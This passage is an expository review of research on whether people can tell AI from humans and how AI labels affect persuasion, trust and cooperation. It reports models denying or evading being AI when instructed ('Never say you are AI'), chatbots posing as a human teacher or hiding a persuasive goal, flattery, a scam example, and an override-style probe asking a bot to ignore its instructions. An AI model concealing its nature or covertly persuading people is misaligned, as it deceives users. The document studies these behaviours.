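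Interrogators most often explained their verdicts by citing writing style (27%), such as a typing error, or the flow of the conversation (23%). Many had only a gut feeling. Interrogators were right more often when they had noticed how a witness handled questions or that a witness didn't know something, since a model has to pretend not to know things that most people don't know. Some judged ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, to be human because it was sarcastic or rude, which they didn't expect of an AI. They evidently pictured AI as a polite, helpful assistant.

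Again, neither knowledge of language models nor frequent chatbot use consistently predicted accuracy. The students did better than the Prolific participants, perhaps because they could ask fellow students about campus life, but they still picked GPT-4.5 over a fellow student as the human in most games. The participants included no AI experts, weren't paid for correct verdicts, and weren't told after each game whether they had been right, so the study can't show how judges with more motivation or training would do.

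Models have done worse in other experiments. In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) followed Turing's instructions more closely in a three-player game with GPT-4, and only one participant mistook the model for the human. They conclude that it is premature to claim that a model has passed. Differences in the model, its instructions or the length of the game could explain why Jones and Bergen's result was different, and the drop without a persona shows that instructions alone can make a large difference. A fraudster needs only one workable set-up in which a model passes, so a failure under a different set-up is weak evidence that models can't be used this way.

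People who only read a conversation, as on a public forum, also find it hard to tell whether humans or an AI wrote it. Participants in *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) compared human group discussions with ones generated by GPT-4o or Llama 3, and picked out the human discussion 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy rose with the length of the discussion up to eight messages and then seemed to fall, although only the result at eight was statistically significant.

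### When nobody is playing a detection game

Turing-test interrogators know that one witness is a machine, and their only task is to identify it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to ordinary life, where people are usually focused on something else. Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser for up to five minutes each and answered again. The researchers had assigned the adviser an answer to defend, which might be false. In the fourth experiment the adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant, and the instructions called both "an advisor".

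Afterwards, 94% of the people who had talked to GPT-5 said that their adviser was an AI, but so did 53% of the people who had talked to a human. Much of the 94% may therefore come from a readiness to assume that any adviser in an online study is a machine. If half of all advisers had been human, people who answered "AI" would have been right only 64% of the time, while those who answered "human" would have been right 89% of the time, because so few people thought GPT-5 was human.

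GPT-5's messages did contain clues that it was an AI. The median gap between messages was similar, at 30 seconds for the model and 32 for the humans, but the model's messages were about four times as long, with a median of 237 characters against 56. It therefore produced a character every 120 milliseconds, compared with 570 for the humans, which the researchers think could have been a strong cue. It also used mathematics in 59% of conversations, against 13% for human advisers, and relied more on analogies and flattery. The experiment didn't vary these features separately, so it can't show which of them led people to identify the model, but matching reply times alone clearly wasn't enough to prevent it.

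The same model, GPT-5, beat real people at seeming human in the 15-minute Turing tests. In those tests it had a persona and a 300-character limit, while here it was told to argue about physics. Whether people recognise a model as an AI seems to depend at least as much on what its operator has it do as on which model it is.

In the study's main comparison, people ended up choosing the adviser's assigned answer in 83% of conversations with GPT-5 and 65% of those with human advisers. The groups differed both in the advisers' words and in people's beliefs about who was advising them, like opposite corners of the earlier two-by-two table. The share of people who believed their adviser was an AI differed by about 41 percentage points between the groups, so the 18-point gap in persuasion includes part of whatever effect that belief has.

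The size of that effect is unclear because only nine people took GPT-5 for a human. It persuaded 89% of them on the final question, compared with 69% of those who recognised it, but with so few people the difference could be chance. Human advisers persuaded 51% of people in one belief group and 47% in the other. Participants guessed who their adviser was after the conversation, so the problems described in the previous section apply here too.

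The adviser's record mattered more for the model than for humans. Participants saw the right answer after each conversation. In the last conversation, they agreed with GPT-5 90% of the time if it had defended the correct answer in all four earlier ones, and 55% of the time if it had been wrong in half of them. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%. This resembles what Dietvorst and colleagues argue, that people lose confidence faster in an algorithm than in a human after seeing it make mistakes, although half of the participants with human advisers also thought their adviser was an AI. Jones, Wong and colleagues offer another explanation, that human advisers often couldn't explain even a correct answer well enough to get any credit for it.

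Without feedback, people hardly adjusted to how accurate the model had been. In the third experiment, which used GPT-4.5, a model that had been wrong in every earlier conversation persuaded 48% of people to give up a correct answer, compared with 38% for a model that had always been right. This difference was not statistically significant. With feedback, the figures were 21% and 67%. People may correctly believe that they are talking to an AI without knowing whether to trust that particular AI.

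### Asking the sender

People who are unsure whether they are dealing with a human or an AI can ask. In *REALITYTEST* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, studied how people do this. The researchers first surveyed 503 people in the UK, 62.6% of whom remembered having been unsure about this. About 90% of those experiences were commercial, mostly in customer service. Scams were rare, so the researchers also collected cases from 50 Reddit threads.

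They then gave 784 people from 49 countries the last turn of an ambiguous conversation, as text or a recording, and asked what they would say next to find out whether the other party was human. This produced 3,152 queries in five languages. Only 31% of the queries were direct, such as "Are you a bot?" Another 18% asked about the other party's life ("Are you married?"), 11% asked for something a machine might be unable to do, such as a video call, and 3% tried a known trick, such as telling the other party to ignore its instructions and provide a pancake recipe. The remaining 37% didn't explicitly probe. Some of these came from people who had misunderstood the task, but others came from people who looked for confirmation elsewhere or ended the conversation.

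People asked directly most often in customer service and least often in scams and other deceptive situations. They also rarely asked in dating scenarios, presumably because a real match might take offence. So asking would be most useful, and most awkward, for Anna's suspicious correspondent. Even 31% is probably higher than in real life, since the researchers had told everyone to find out. Jones and Bergen's interrogators, whose only task was to identify the human, asked directly in 19% of games.

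The researchers next put the direct questions to 17 text models and six speech models playing roles such as a bank's customer service agent. They didn't instruct the models on whether to reveal that the agent was an AI. Text models disclosed it in 8% to 92% of replies, depending on the model, and speech models in 10% to 57%. Evasive answers counted as failures to disclose, so a model with a rate of 8% did not necessarily claim to be human in the other 92% of replies. Among text models, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest rate, and Google's models were among the lowest. OpenAI's ranged from 13% for GPT-4o to 86% for GPT-5.1. These models date from spring 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

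The wording of the question accounted for more of the variation in replies (26% in text and 37% in speech) than the choice of model did (18% and 10%). A tester who asks only "Are you an AI?" could therefore get a misleading disclosure rate. The models also disclosed less often in the deceptive scenarios than in customer service, although their instructions didn't tell them to hide that they were AIs.

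The researchers also varied the instructions for the three best models of each kind. These models disclosed that they were AI in 75% to 91% of replies when they had no role to play, and in 52% to 78% when they had one. Adding the sentence "Never say you are AI" reduced the rate to between 3% and 27%. *RealityTest*, AISI's summary of the work, reports that Claude Opus's rate fell from close to 90% to below 5%. Longer conversations had no consistent effect.

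*Disclosure by Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should train models to admit that they are AIs whenever someone asks directly. A company or a criminal can remove a robot icon from a chat window, but trained behaviour would stay with the model wherever it is used. People who enjoy role-play with an AI character could carry on undisturbed unless they asked. The researchers tested six text models, most of which disclosed almost every time as plain assistants. When instructed not to admit to being AI, all six disclosed less than 1.5% of the time. Putting "Always disclose you are AI when asked" before that instruction raised the rate, but it stayed below 25%. The researchers hope that training methods would hold up better against such instructions. They also accept that disclosure on request can't help people who never think to ask, such as parents who hear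 a cloned voice and believe it is their kidnapped child.

For now, an admission is far more informative than a denial. The man on the dating site puts the chance that Anna is a bot at 34%. Suppose he asks her outright, and that a model with a scammer's instructions would admit to being an AI 5% of the time. If Anna says that she is an AI, he knows she is a bot. If she says anything else, the odds that she is a bot are multiplied by 0.95, which lowers the chance only from 34% to 33%.

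## Changing minds on political and factual questions

Opinions are easy to measure, so they are a convenient way to test the label's effect. Researchers ask people how strongly they support a policy, or how sure they are that a claim is true, usually on a scale from 0 to 100. People then read a message or talk to a chatbot and answer the same question again. If they discount what they believe a machine wrote, their answers should change less with an AI label than with a human one.

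### Experiments with a human label

Gallegos and colleagues ran their experiment in July 2024 with 1,601 Americans. Each person read one message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as paying college athletes. The researchers chose policies on which few people hold firm views and had the model use evidence and expert endorsement, because a label can't weaken a message that doesn't persuade anyone. Support rose by 9.74 points on average. It rose 1.04 points less when the message was labelled as AI-written than when it was labelled as human-written, a difference that chance could easily produce.

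This null result carries weight because most people believed the labels. The share of readers who thought an AI had written the message was at least 84 percentage points higher under the AI label than under the human one. Correcting for the few disbelievers, as in the earlier section on dilution, turns the interval for the label (−2.89 to 0.80) into one of about −3.4 to 1.0 for belief itself. So believing that an AI wrote the message might have cost it up to a third of its effect, but probably cost it much less. (The published article counts 57 people who doubted the human label, where the preprint had 74.)

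Gallegos and colleagues also included a group who saw no label, of whom 39% thought a human had written the message, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure. The AI label also made almost no difference to persuasion compared with no label (0.11 points). Of the five personal characteristics examined, only age changed the label's effect. Older people moved 3.13 points less under the AI label than under the human one, but this result was only just significant after a correction for multiple tests and needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

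The label may have helped the AI by calling it an "expert AI model" trained in US policy. A plain "written by AI" label might do worse.

Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, used conversations instead of single messages. Their 955 participants each described a conspiracy theory they believed or, if they had none, some other belief that most experts reject. GPT-4o then argued against it over two rounds. The researchers introduced the model to some participants as an AI and to others as an "expert", without saying that the expert was human. Confidence in the conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points and in the other beliefs by about 5, and how they introduced the model made no significant difference.

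The deception only partly worked. In their comments afterwards, 45% of the people in the "expert" group referred to their partner as a human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. If those who wrote enough were typical, about a third of the group didn't believe their partner was human, which would have shrunk any effect of the label by about a third.

Boissin and colleagues also report a Bayes factor, which measures how much better one statistical model predicts the data than another. It favoured the "no effect" model by about 518,000 to 1 over a model with six extra terms, which covered the label, the chatbot's tone, and their combinations with each other and with the type of belief. The figure is evidence against adding all six terms together, so it greatly overstates the evidence against an effect of the label alone.

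Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet argue that state colleges should charge undocumented immigrants the lower fees they charge residents. The model told about half of roughly 2,500 people that it was an AI assistant called Claude, and told the others that it was Nicole, a teacher in El Paso, Texas. Compared with an unrelated video, the conversations raised support by 0.363 points on a five-point scale, of which 0.206 points remained after five weeks. The difference in support between the Nicole and Claude groups was 0.00 points (standard error 0.033) at first and 0.018 (standard error 0.038) five weeks later.

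The estimate is precise enough to exclude a difference of more than about a fifth of the chatbot's immediate effect, but it is unclear what it measures. Chen and colleagues report no check on whether participants believed Nicole was a teacher, and her scripted greeting begins with the words "AI Assistant:". If participants saw those words, few can have believed this. The two groups also differed in more than the label, because Nicole wrote less than Claude, with a median of 233 words per conversation against 286.

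### An experiment in which the human label won

In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) expected the AI label to help because they thought people would lose less face by backing down in front of a machine and would consider it more neutral. They recruited British and American people with negative views of the COVID-19 vaccine and had Claude Sonnet 4 debate a pandemic conspiracy theory with them for three rounds.

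The researchers tried to make the human label believable. They described the partner as a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker, and gave each a backstory. They also added delays and occasional spelling mistakes, and ran the experiment only during office hours. Under both labels, a second copy of the model rewrote every reply to sound human, so that the style wouldn't differ.

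Confidence in the conspiracy theory fell by about 13 points when the partner was labeled human and 7 points when the partner was labeled an AI. This 5.9-point gap is the clearest evidence so far that the same arguments can be more persuasive when people believe they come from a human.

The size of the gap is less certain, because Ballot and colleagues dropped 87 people, about a third of the human-label group, who doubted that their partner was human. They did not screen the AI-label group in the same way. If the excluded people's confidence fell by 7 points, like that of the others who thought they were talking to an AI, the estimate stands. If their confidence did not change because they were too suspicious, the gap between everyone who got the human label and everyone who got the AI label falls to under 2 points, which chance could explain. The excluded people resembled the others in age,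 education and initial belief, but the researchers did not measure suspiciousness.

The table compares the four experiments that gave some people a human label.

| Experiment | Human label | Did people believe it? | Extra persuasion under the human label (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallegos and colleagues | Policy expert | 89% did | 1.0 point out of 100 (−0.8 to 2.9) |
| Boissin and colleagues | "Expert" | 45% called the partner human, 21% suspected an AI | Not significant |
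| Chen and colleagues | Nicole, a teacher | No check reported | 0.00 points on a five-point scale (−0.06 to 0.06) |
| Ballot and colleagues | Student, journalist or trainee social worker | About two-thirds did; the researchers dropped the rest | 5.9 points out of 100 (2.6 to 9.2) |

Ballot and colleagues suggest two reasons why their result differs from that of Boissin and colleagues, whose procedure they largely copied. Health matters more to people than topics like the assassination of John F. Kennedy, so they may look harder at who is advising them. The public may also have grown warier of chatbots between the two experiments. Another possibility is that people who distrust vaccines see a company's chatbot as one more official voice.

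The AI-label group rated their partner as less neutral than the human-label group did, the opposite of what Sundar's machine heuristic predicts. This difference statistically accounted for about two-thirds of the gap in persuasion. But people gave these ratings after the debate, so some may have called their partner biased because they had just resisted the partner's argument.

Other evidence on correcting false beliefs is mixed. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* (2026), a review, describes studies by Ji and Zhang in which an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, although strong arguments partly offset this. Boissin and colleagues mention a working paper by Goel and colleagues in which corrections persuaded people more when they seemed to come from a human expert. Chen and colleagues cite the same paper as evidence that labels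 hardly matter, so it is hard to count as evidence for either view.

### A label that told people nothing new

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested whether a chatbot becomes less persuasive when a notice identifies it as an AI, and whether adding the chatbot's goal to the notice reduces persuasion further. They didn't use a human label. In late July 2026, 1,500 UK adults each talked to GPT-5.6 Terra about one of 60 policies, for two to six rounds. The model had instructions to persuade them with facts and evidence, and not to reveal this goal.

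A third of the participants saw a plain chat window. Another third first saw a card with the European Union's "AI generated" badge and a statement that their partner was "an AI chatbot, not a person". The card stayed up for at least ten seconds, and banners above and below the chat repeated the message throughout. The final third saw the same card with an intent disclosure added. The disclosure began "Important: This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion", named the position the chatbot would argue for, and quoted its instructions, including the one to hide its aim. The software gave the model no information about which version a participant had seen.

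Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points in the plain window, 13.1 points with the AI label and 6.3 points with the intent disclosure. The AI label changed persuasion by only 0.06 points after adjustment for people's starting opinions.

The result is fairly good evidence that when people already recognise something as a chatbot, even a large notice saying so does almost nothing to protect them from its arguments. They hadn't overlooked the notice, since 98% of those who saw it remembered it. But almost everyone in the plain window also knew that they were talking to an AI, and 29.5% even remembered seeing an AI label that had never been there. We can therefore learn almost nothing from this result about what would happen if people took the chatbot for a human campaigner.

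Gallegos and colleagues also report a null result, but it supports a different conclusion. Their labels led most people in one group to believe the author was human and most people in another to believe it was an AI, yet opinions moved by about the same amount in both groups. This is evidence that believing a message came from an AI does little to change how persuasive it is, at least for short, factual messages on policies that few people care much about. The two studies therefore shouldn't be counted together as showing that people don't mind whether an AI is persuading them.

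### Telling people what the chatbot is for

The intent disclosure cut persuasion roughly in half, and its estimated effect was negative for all 60 policies. Friestad and Wright's Persuasion Knowledge Model could explain this. People know a good deal about how advertisers, salespeople and politicians try to influence them, but they use this knowledge only when they recognise that someone is trying to persuade them. They can then doubt the claims, argue back or end the conversation, and they tend to think worse of whoever is behind the attempt.

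According to this model, a notice reduces persuasion only if it reveals an attempt to persuade people that they would otherwise have missed. "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion" reveals such an attempt, but "You are talking to an AI" does not, because people often use chatbots for ordinary tasks such as finding recipes and making spreadsheets.

The other measurements were consistent with this result. On seven-point scales, people who saw the intent disclosure scored 0.71 points higher on awareness that their partner was trying to persuade them, and 0.49 points higher on mentally arguing against what it said, than people who saw only the AI label. They also disagreed more often in writing, with phrases such as "I disagree" or "not convinced" appearing in the messages of 15.5% of them, compared with about 7% of people in each of the other groups. The AI label on its own did not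 significantly change any of these measures.

Another possible explanation is reactance, the urge to push back when someone seems to threaten one's freedom to think as one likes. Psychologists usually expect reactance to involve anger as well as counterarguments, but anger stayed near the bottom of the scale in all three groups, so people seem to have been more wary than annoyed. However, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr asked about all these reactions after measuring opinions, so they can't show that arguing back caused the drop in persuasion.

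The results also don't show which part of the disclosure caused the effect. A single card described the chatbot's goal, its methods and its instruction to hide the goal, and the secrecy may have bothered participants more than the goal itself. Participants also already knew that a campaign for the policy was behind the conversation, so the effect might be larger among people who have no such hint.

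Alternatively, some people may have changed their minds as much as anyone else but not admitted it. Someone who has just read that a chatbot will try to change their opinion may not want to report that it succeeded. Measuring behaviour would help settle this.

People moved 6.3 points in the chatbot's direction even when they could see its instructions. Participants could leave after two required rounds, but those who saw the intent disclosure wrote slightly more messages than those in the plain window (3.4 against 3.0). Outside a paid study, many of them would presumably have ignored the campaign from the start.

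This result is a bigger concern for designing persuasion tests than the one for the AI label. Telling participants in a consent form that a chatbot will try to change their opinions could greatly lower the measured effect, even if the form never uses the word "AI".

### Lower marks for AI authors

Many other papers report that AI labels reduce persuasion, and the survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, by Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, describes this as a common finding. But the choice of measure matters. In much of the work the survey cites for this penalty, people gave their opinion of a text or its author rather than their opinion of a policy before and after reading.

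Palmer and Spirling found that readers liked political arguments slightly less when they learned that an "AI algorithm" had written them. Zhang and Gosline compared advertisements by ChatGPT with advertisements by human experts. Readers thought ChatGPT's were better, even after learning who had written each one, but the gap narrowed because they then rated the human advertisements more highly. Teigen and colleagues found that people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as written by an AI than when they were labeled as written by a human, especially a human expert.

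People can judge an argument persuasive without being persuaded by it. Chen and colleagues point out that people's ratings of a message's effectiveness rarely match its actual effect on opinions. Gallegos and colleagues make a similar point about quality ratings, and give it as their reason for measuring attitudes directly.

Some of the penalty comes from how readers judge the author's effort and has little to do with the argument. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) told readers what percentage of a text an AI had written. One reader of a persuasive text labeled 40% AI-written commented that using AI "gives the impression of just being lazy". A reader who thinks an author is lazy can still accept a good point the author makes, for example about drug prices.

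Political campaigns can also lose trust by using chatbots. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom to imagine a political campaign contacting them. They varied whether a human or a chatbot would make contact, and whether the aim was to inform or to persuade. People found the chatbot less acceptable than the human and more threatening to their autonomy. They also expected it to do less good, were more inclined to avoid the campaign in future and trusted the organisation behind it less. An openly persuasive aim had similar negative effects.

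In the chat experiment the same researchers ran a few months later, the campaign incurred a penalty for the intent disclosure but not for the AI label. This is what one would expect if the earlier penalty came from learning that a machine was involved, because people in the unlabelled chat already knew that.

#### Does the outcome explain the disagreement?

The two sets of findings are compatible if an AI label lowers people's ratings but doesn't change how much their opinions move. The best evidence for this comes from studies that measured more than one outcome. According to the survey, Böhm and colleagues found that people rated an adviser as less competent when they knew it was an AI, but rated the advice just as highly and were just as willing to use or share it. Gallegos and colleagues found no effect of the label on how accurate people thought the message was or on whether they would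 share it.

These two results suggest dividing the outcomes slightly differently, because the label affected people's ratings of the source but not their ratings of the message. This distinction would also explain the complaints about laziness, which concern the author.

The pattern has exceptions in both directions. Teigen and colleagues and Zhang and Gosline found that labels affected ratings of the text itself. Schneiders and colleagues found that people were more willing to act on legal advice from a language model than on a lawyer's when they didn't know the source, but not when they knew it. An intention to act is closer to a decision than to a rating. Matz and colleagues found that disclosing the AI's involvement hardly affected ratings of messages it had tailored to the reader's personality. In the experiment by Ballot and colleagues, the label affected belief in the conspiracy theory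 itself.

Part of the explanation may be how much a study draws attention to the source. In *Label Over Logic* (2026), participants ranked types of source for online comments, placing human authors first, AI far below them, and undisclosed sources last. Such a ranking focuses people entirely on the source, while someone reading a single message about college athletes also has the athletes to think about.

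The type of outcome explains much, but not all, of the disagreement. Penalties are most consistent when people judge the source, but they also appear in some studies of texts and intentions. Most experiments that measured opinions before and after a message found little or no effect, though Ballot and colleagues found a substantial one. At the least, testers shouldn't use ratings of AI-labelled messages to estimate how much those messages change minds.

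### Do the facts do the work?

A popular explanation for the null results is that readers respond to the facts in a message. If a reader changes his mind because he has learned something new, it shouldn't matter much who told him. Boissin and colleagues draw this conclusion from their experiment, and Gallegos and colleagues suggest that labels may have especially little effect on evidence-based messages.

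Costello, Pennycook and Rand tested the role of evidence in *Just the facts* (2025). They had GPT-4 argue against the conspiracy beliefs of 1,297 people in eight versions of the conversation. The conversations still reduced belief when participants were told that the AI aimed to change their minds, when they were asked to debate it, when the model kept its explanations short, and when it simply offered information without trying to persuade. The effect disappeared only when the model had to persuade people without any counterevidence. Noels and colleagues report a study of voters by Lin and colleagues in which arguing without facts or evidence cut a model's persuasive effect by more than half but did not eliminate it.

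This is good evidence that the chatbot needed facts. The source may still matter, because a fact persuades only someone who believes it. Few people stop to check a statistic during a chat, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that the number of factual claims a persuader makes seems to predict persuasion whether or not the claims are accurate. People who accept false claims as readily as true ones are trusting the source. On that view, AI labels made little difference in most of these experiments because people trusted an AI about as much as a human expert on the facts in question. Damaging that trust should then reduce persuasion, even if the facts stay the same.

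*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) shows that a model is less persuasive when people think it is politically biased. In the study, ChatGPT talked to 2,144 Americans about an economic belief they held but most economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some participants first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured the opposing party. The strongest version included a picture of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with a politician from that party.

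Agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 when people saw no warning, and by 0.86 points, or 28% less, when they saw the strongest one. The model had the same instructions each time, and everyone knew it was an AI. People who read the strongest warning wrote more and argued more than the others, much like those who saw the intent disclosure in the UK experiment.

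Both experiments support a moderate version of the facts explanation. About half of the persuasion remained after the intent disclosure and nearly three-quarters after the warning about bias, so much of it came from the content. But how much of the content people accepted depended on their beliefs about the source's motives and loyalties, and the word "AI" apparently told most participants little about these. Ballot and colleagues suspect that their participants already distrusted chatbots, and to such people the word itself may suggest something about motives.

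*Just the facts* may conflict less than it seems to with the result for intent disclosure. Telling people that the AI aimed to change their minds didn't eliminate its effect, but the chatbot in the UK experiment also kept some of its effect when people knew its purpose. With about 160 people in each version, *Just the facts* could reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.3 standard deviations, by the rule of thumb given earlier, so it could have missed a drop of 0.25, the size that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured. The disclosures also differed in tone, since a researcher's remark that an AI will challenge a conspiracy theory is much less alarming than a campaign's secret instructions.

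The facts explanation is weakest for messages that contain few facts. Gallegos and colleagues expect a larger penalty for AI messages that rely on personal stories or try to sound human. Boissin and colleagues varied the tone and found that a human-sounding chatbot was equally persuasive under either label, but it was still presenting evidence. Nicole is a closer test, because Chen and colleagues told the model to build rapport, show vulnerability and respond to people's feelings as well as their arguments. If participants had clearly believed that she was a teacher, the difference of 0.00 would be strong evidence against a penalty for personal appeals.

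Anna's plea for the dog is even less like a policy argument. A reader who doubts a claim about tuition fees can look it up or compare it with what he already knows. A reader of Anna's plea has only her word for the dog, the operation and the missing £40, and if she isn't a real person, the dog probably doesn't exist either.

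## Trust, cooperation and doing what one is asked

Economists often study how people treat one another through games played for real money. A player who trusts the wrong partner loses money, whereas changing an answer on an opinion scale has no financial consequence. Much of the evidence on how people treat partners they believe are machines comes from three of these games.

In the trust game, the first player decides whether to put money at risk, and the second player then shares the proceeds or keeps them. In the version that Karpus, Krüger and colleagues used in *Algorithm exploitation* (2021), the first player could end the game with 30 points each or let the second player decide. The second player then chose between 70 points each and 100 points for himself with nothing for the first player.

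In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. A rejection leaves both with nothing, so a low offer is risky.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players decide at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, gave each player 30 points if both cooperated and 17 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 37 and the other player got 0. A player scores more by defecting whatever the other does, but both score less if they both defect than if they both cooperate. When the same pair plays many rounds, each can reward or punish what the other did in the previous round, which makes cooperation easier to sustain.

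A man deciding whether to send Anna £40 is most like the first player in the trust game, since he takes a risk and depends on her honesty. If she has spent weeks being kind to him, he may feel more like the second player, who has received something and must decide whether to repay it. Believing that the messages come from an AI could affect people differently in these two roles.

### The cost of the word "bot"

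Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, had 698 people play at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. About half played another person, and the rest played a learning algorithm called S++. In each group, some people were told correctly whether their partner was a person or a machine, and others were told the opposite. This was the two-by-two design described earlier, except that partners made moves in the game instead of sending messages.

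People cooperated in 46% of rounds with the algorithm and 41% with humans, but telling people their partner was a bot reduced cooperation by about 10 percentage points. The algorithm got more cooperation than a real human when it passed as human, and lost that advantage when people knew it was an algorithm. The invented figures for the dog at the clinic also had a positive content effect and a negative belief effect.

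The label made no significant difference to cooperation in the first round. In the second and third, people cooperated less with supposed bots, whether or not the partner had cooperated so far, and they were still doing so at the end. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues told another 190 people that players seemed to do better if they treated the bot like a human, but this had no visible effect. Some of the later gap may have come from the algorithm's own play, because S++ lowers its expectations of a partner who keeps defecting and then becomes less likely to seek mutual cooperation. Only people's beliefs differed at the start, but after that the label could also affect how the partner played by changing how people treated it.

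S++ was a specialised algorithm that predates today's chatbots, but the penalty has also appeared with a language model. In *When Trust Collides*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had 30 people play 50 rounds against each of three opponents, described as a human, a rule-based program and a language model. GPT-4 Turbo chose the moves for all three. A researcher in a neighbouring glass-walled room passed on its choices and, in the "human" match, pretended to be the player. People cooperated in 54% of rounds with the supposed human and about 48% with each supposed machine. Only the description of the opponent varied at the outset, so this is good evidence that people cooperate less when they believe they are playing a machine. But with so few participants, the gap between the human and the language model could be anywhere from about 1 to 12 percentage points.

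### Exploiting a partner one trusts

People might cooperate less with a machine because they expect it to let them down, or because they expect it to cooperate and want to take advantage of that. To tell these explanations apart, Karpus and colleagues asked American participants to predict what their partner would do. They told participants truthfully whether they were playing a human or an AI, and programmed the AI to cooperate as often as humans had in the same role. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) repeated two of the games with 600 people in Japan.

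*Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger experiment in which ChatGPT sometimes made a participant's decision. The participant still received whatever the decision earned, so a human could still gain or lose.

The table gives the share of people who cooperated with a human partner, then the share who cooperated with an AI. The Stag Hunt is a game in which a player does best by cooperating if the other player cooperates too.

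| Decision | Karpus and colleagues, United States | Karpus and colleagues, Japan | Dvorak and colleagues, ChatGPT deciding for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, first player takes the risk | 74%, 78% | 68%, 79% | 74%, 62% |
| Trust game, second player shares | 75%, 34% | 66%, 56% | – |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49%, 36% | 41%, 42% | 56%, 49% |
| Stag Hunt | 86%, 80% | – | 76%, 70% |

The American second players expected an AI to cooperate about as often as a human (83% against 79%), yet they shared with it less than half as often as with a human. Distrust can't explain this, because a second player already knows his partner has taken the risk. A desire to beat the machine isn't a good explanation either. Few people abandoned a cooperative partner in the Stag Hunt, where doing so would have put them ahead of that partner but earned them less than cooperating.

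Nobody exchanged messages in these games, so the partner's words couldn't affect the result. But telling people that they were playing an AI changed what the partner could lose, as well as who they thought was making the decision. When a second player kept all 100 points, a human partner lost 70 points that would have become real money, while an AI had no use for money. Some people may have been greedier because they weren't hurting anyone. In a later version the AI earned money for an institution, and people still exploited it in the trust game, but taking money from an institution may feel less harmful than taking it from a person.

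When a real person stood to lose, the gaps were smaller. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell by 7 points when ChatGPT made the partner's decision. Second players in the trust game returned about 8% less, and people making offers in the ultimatum game offered about 6% less. The experiments differ in too many ways to show how much it matters that there is a victim. But the smaller gaps seem a better guide to the dog example, because the Support Assistant isn't asking for £40 for itself, and anyone who believes the story will think the dog suffers if they refuse.

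Even these gaps may somewhat overstate the real difference. Dvorak and colleagues asked each person to make two decisions, one that applied if a human was choosing for the partner and one that applied if ChatGPT was. Considering both cases together may encourage people to treat them differently.

Results differ for the first player in the trust game, whose position is closest to that of a fraud victim. American and Japanese first players took the risk at least as often with an AI as with a human, but fewer did so when ChatGPT was deciding for their partner. The American and Japanese players may have been reassured because Karpus and colleagues introduced their AI as a system designed to care about outcomes much as people do. Sample size probably matters too, since the Stag Hunt gap was 6 points in both studies that included the game but was significant only in the larger one.

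Dvorak and colleagues also had a group who didn't know whether a person or ChatGPT had made their partner's decision. On an index of how much their choices helped the players' payoffs, this group scored 0.71, compared with 0.69 for people who knew they were dealing with a human. They scored this high even though they expected others to use ChatGPT often, and people in this condition did hand over 41% of their decisions to it. The small penalty that Zhu and Molnar found among unsure readers did not appear here. If this holds for conversations, testers could warn participants that some partners are AIs without losing much of the behaviour they want to study.

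### Differences between countries

Japanese second players were about 10 points less likely to share with an AI than with a human, compared with 41 points for Americans. In the prisoner's dilemma, Japanese participants cooperated equally with both. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues conclude that people in Japan don't exploit machines in this way. They have good evidence that the countries differ, but weaker evidence that exploitation is absent in Japan, because the 95% interval for Japanese second players includes odds of sharing two-thirds lower with an AI than with a human. The Japanese data are from mid-2021 and the American data are older, so neither set reflects people's current experience with chatbots.

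A disclosed test run only in the United States might therefore show a larger penalty for the AI label than one run elsewhere. Two games are too little evidence to rank whole countries, though.

### Guilt, reputation and the threat of punishment

After each game, Karpus and colleagues asked people how guilty they felt on a scale from 0 to 6. Americans who had exploited a cooperative AI averaged 0.7, compared with 2.5 for Japanese participants. Americans did feel bad about exploiting other humans.

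Differences between the people who exploited the AI and those who exploited humans probably don't explain why the first group reported less guilt. Only a quarter of American second players took everything from a human, and they were presumably among the least prone to guilt. Two-thirds took everything from the AI, so that group must have included many people with ordinary consciences and, if anything, should have reported more guilt.

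Reputation can't explain these results, because the players were anonymous and met only once. Outside the laboratory, reputation could make the difference larger, because a person who has been cheated will remember it and may tell friends, while a chatbot that starts each conversation afresh does neither. That effect could disappear if users think a company records what they say.

Small social punishments also help encourage people to cooperate. Karpus and colleagues give the example of drivers, who may let each other in partly to avoid angry looks, which a self-driving car can't give.

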